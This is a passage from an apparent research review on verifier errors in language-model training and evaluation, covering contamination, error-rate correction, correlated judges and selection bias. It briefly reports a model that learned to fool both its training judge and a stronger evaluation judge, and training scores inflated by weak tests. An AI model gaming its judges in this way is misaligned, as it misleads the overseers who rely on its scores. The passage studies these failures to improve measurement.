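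The table suggests starting with the kind of error the verifier makes. Rechecking rejected answers takes little compute and suits a strict matching rule, but it can't correct a judge that accepts too many wrong answers. A verifier that is more accurate overall may also help less than expected. One classified answers far better than a standard rule but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

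Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against learnable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. This is a problem because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have already seen the test questions. A higher score on an old benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the verifier. Training another copy with random rewards would provide a useful comparison.

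### A separate verifier for the reported score

A verifier used to select outputs or train the model that produced them should not also be used to measure their error rate. In the example with unlimited tries, every submitted answer has passed the verifier, so the apparent error rate is zero, although 95% of the answers are wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't fix this, because d and f describe outputs before the verifier has filtered them. It gives (0 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about −7%.

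Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed their main result if they had used the standard HumanEval tests both to select the programs and to score them. Scores can also mislead during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, while accuracy on separate tests changed by only 0.2.

One of the GeneAgent results may have a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 list biological processes for the MSigDB gene sets, with and without GeneAgent's verification reports. With the reports, 80.7% of the listed terms matched significant results from g:Profiler, compared with 56.0% without them. But g:Profiler was one of the sources for those reports, and the masking for these gene sets covered only a collection in Enrichr. GPT-4 may have repeated some of g:Profiler's results, so the match is weak evidence that the terms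 were correct.

The medical study shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. Vladika and colleagues used GPT-4o to score answers on AMEGA, a set of 20 patient cases with detailed marking criteria. The score for GPT-4o's answers rose from 25.4 to 26.5 after fact-checking, but to 28.3 when GPT-4o simply criticised and rewrote them. The rewritten answers may have been better, or GPT-4o may have scored them higher because they followed its own criticisms. On the tuning questions, GPT-4.1 gave GPT-4o's answers the same average score for correctness before and after fact-checking, while the human review found that a fifth of them had improved.

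A second verifier may share the first one's mistakes. In the first worked example, the verifier passed 725 outputs, of which 60 were wrong. Suppose a second verifier, like the first, ordinarily catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct outputs, but always misses 30 of those 60 errors. It catches 24 of the other 30 and raises 33 false alarms. Correcting for its usual rates gives an estimated error rate of 3.9%, when the true rate is 8.3%. Even a carefully chosen second judge can have this problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to fool its training judge and also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure its real progress.

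People should label a random sample of the final outputs, after all rewriting and selection, and base the reported figure on those labels. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the training verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and publishing a trusted score beside the training score. They also ask researchers to identify the final grader separately.

The separate score stops being independent if developers use it to choose what to release. Suppose they train 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance shifts each version's score with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the highest score will be almost two points too high. The developers can still use that score to pick a version, but they should then measure the chosen version on new questions with new human labels.
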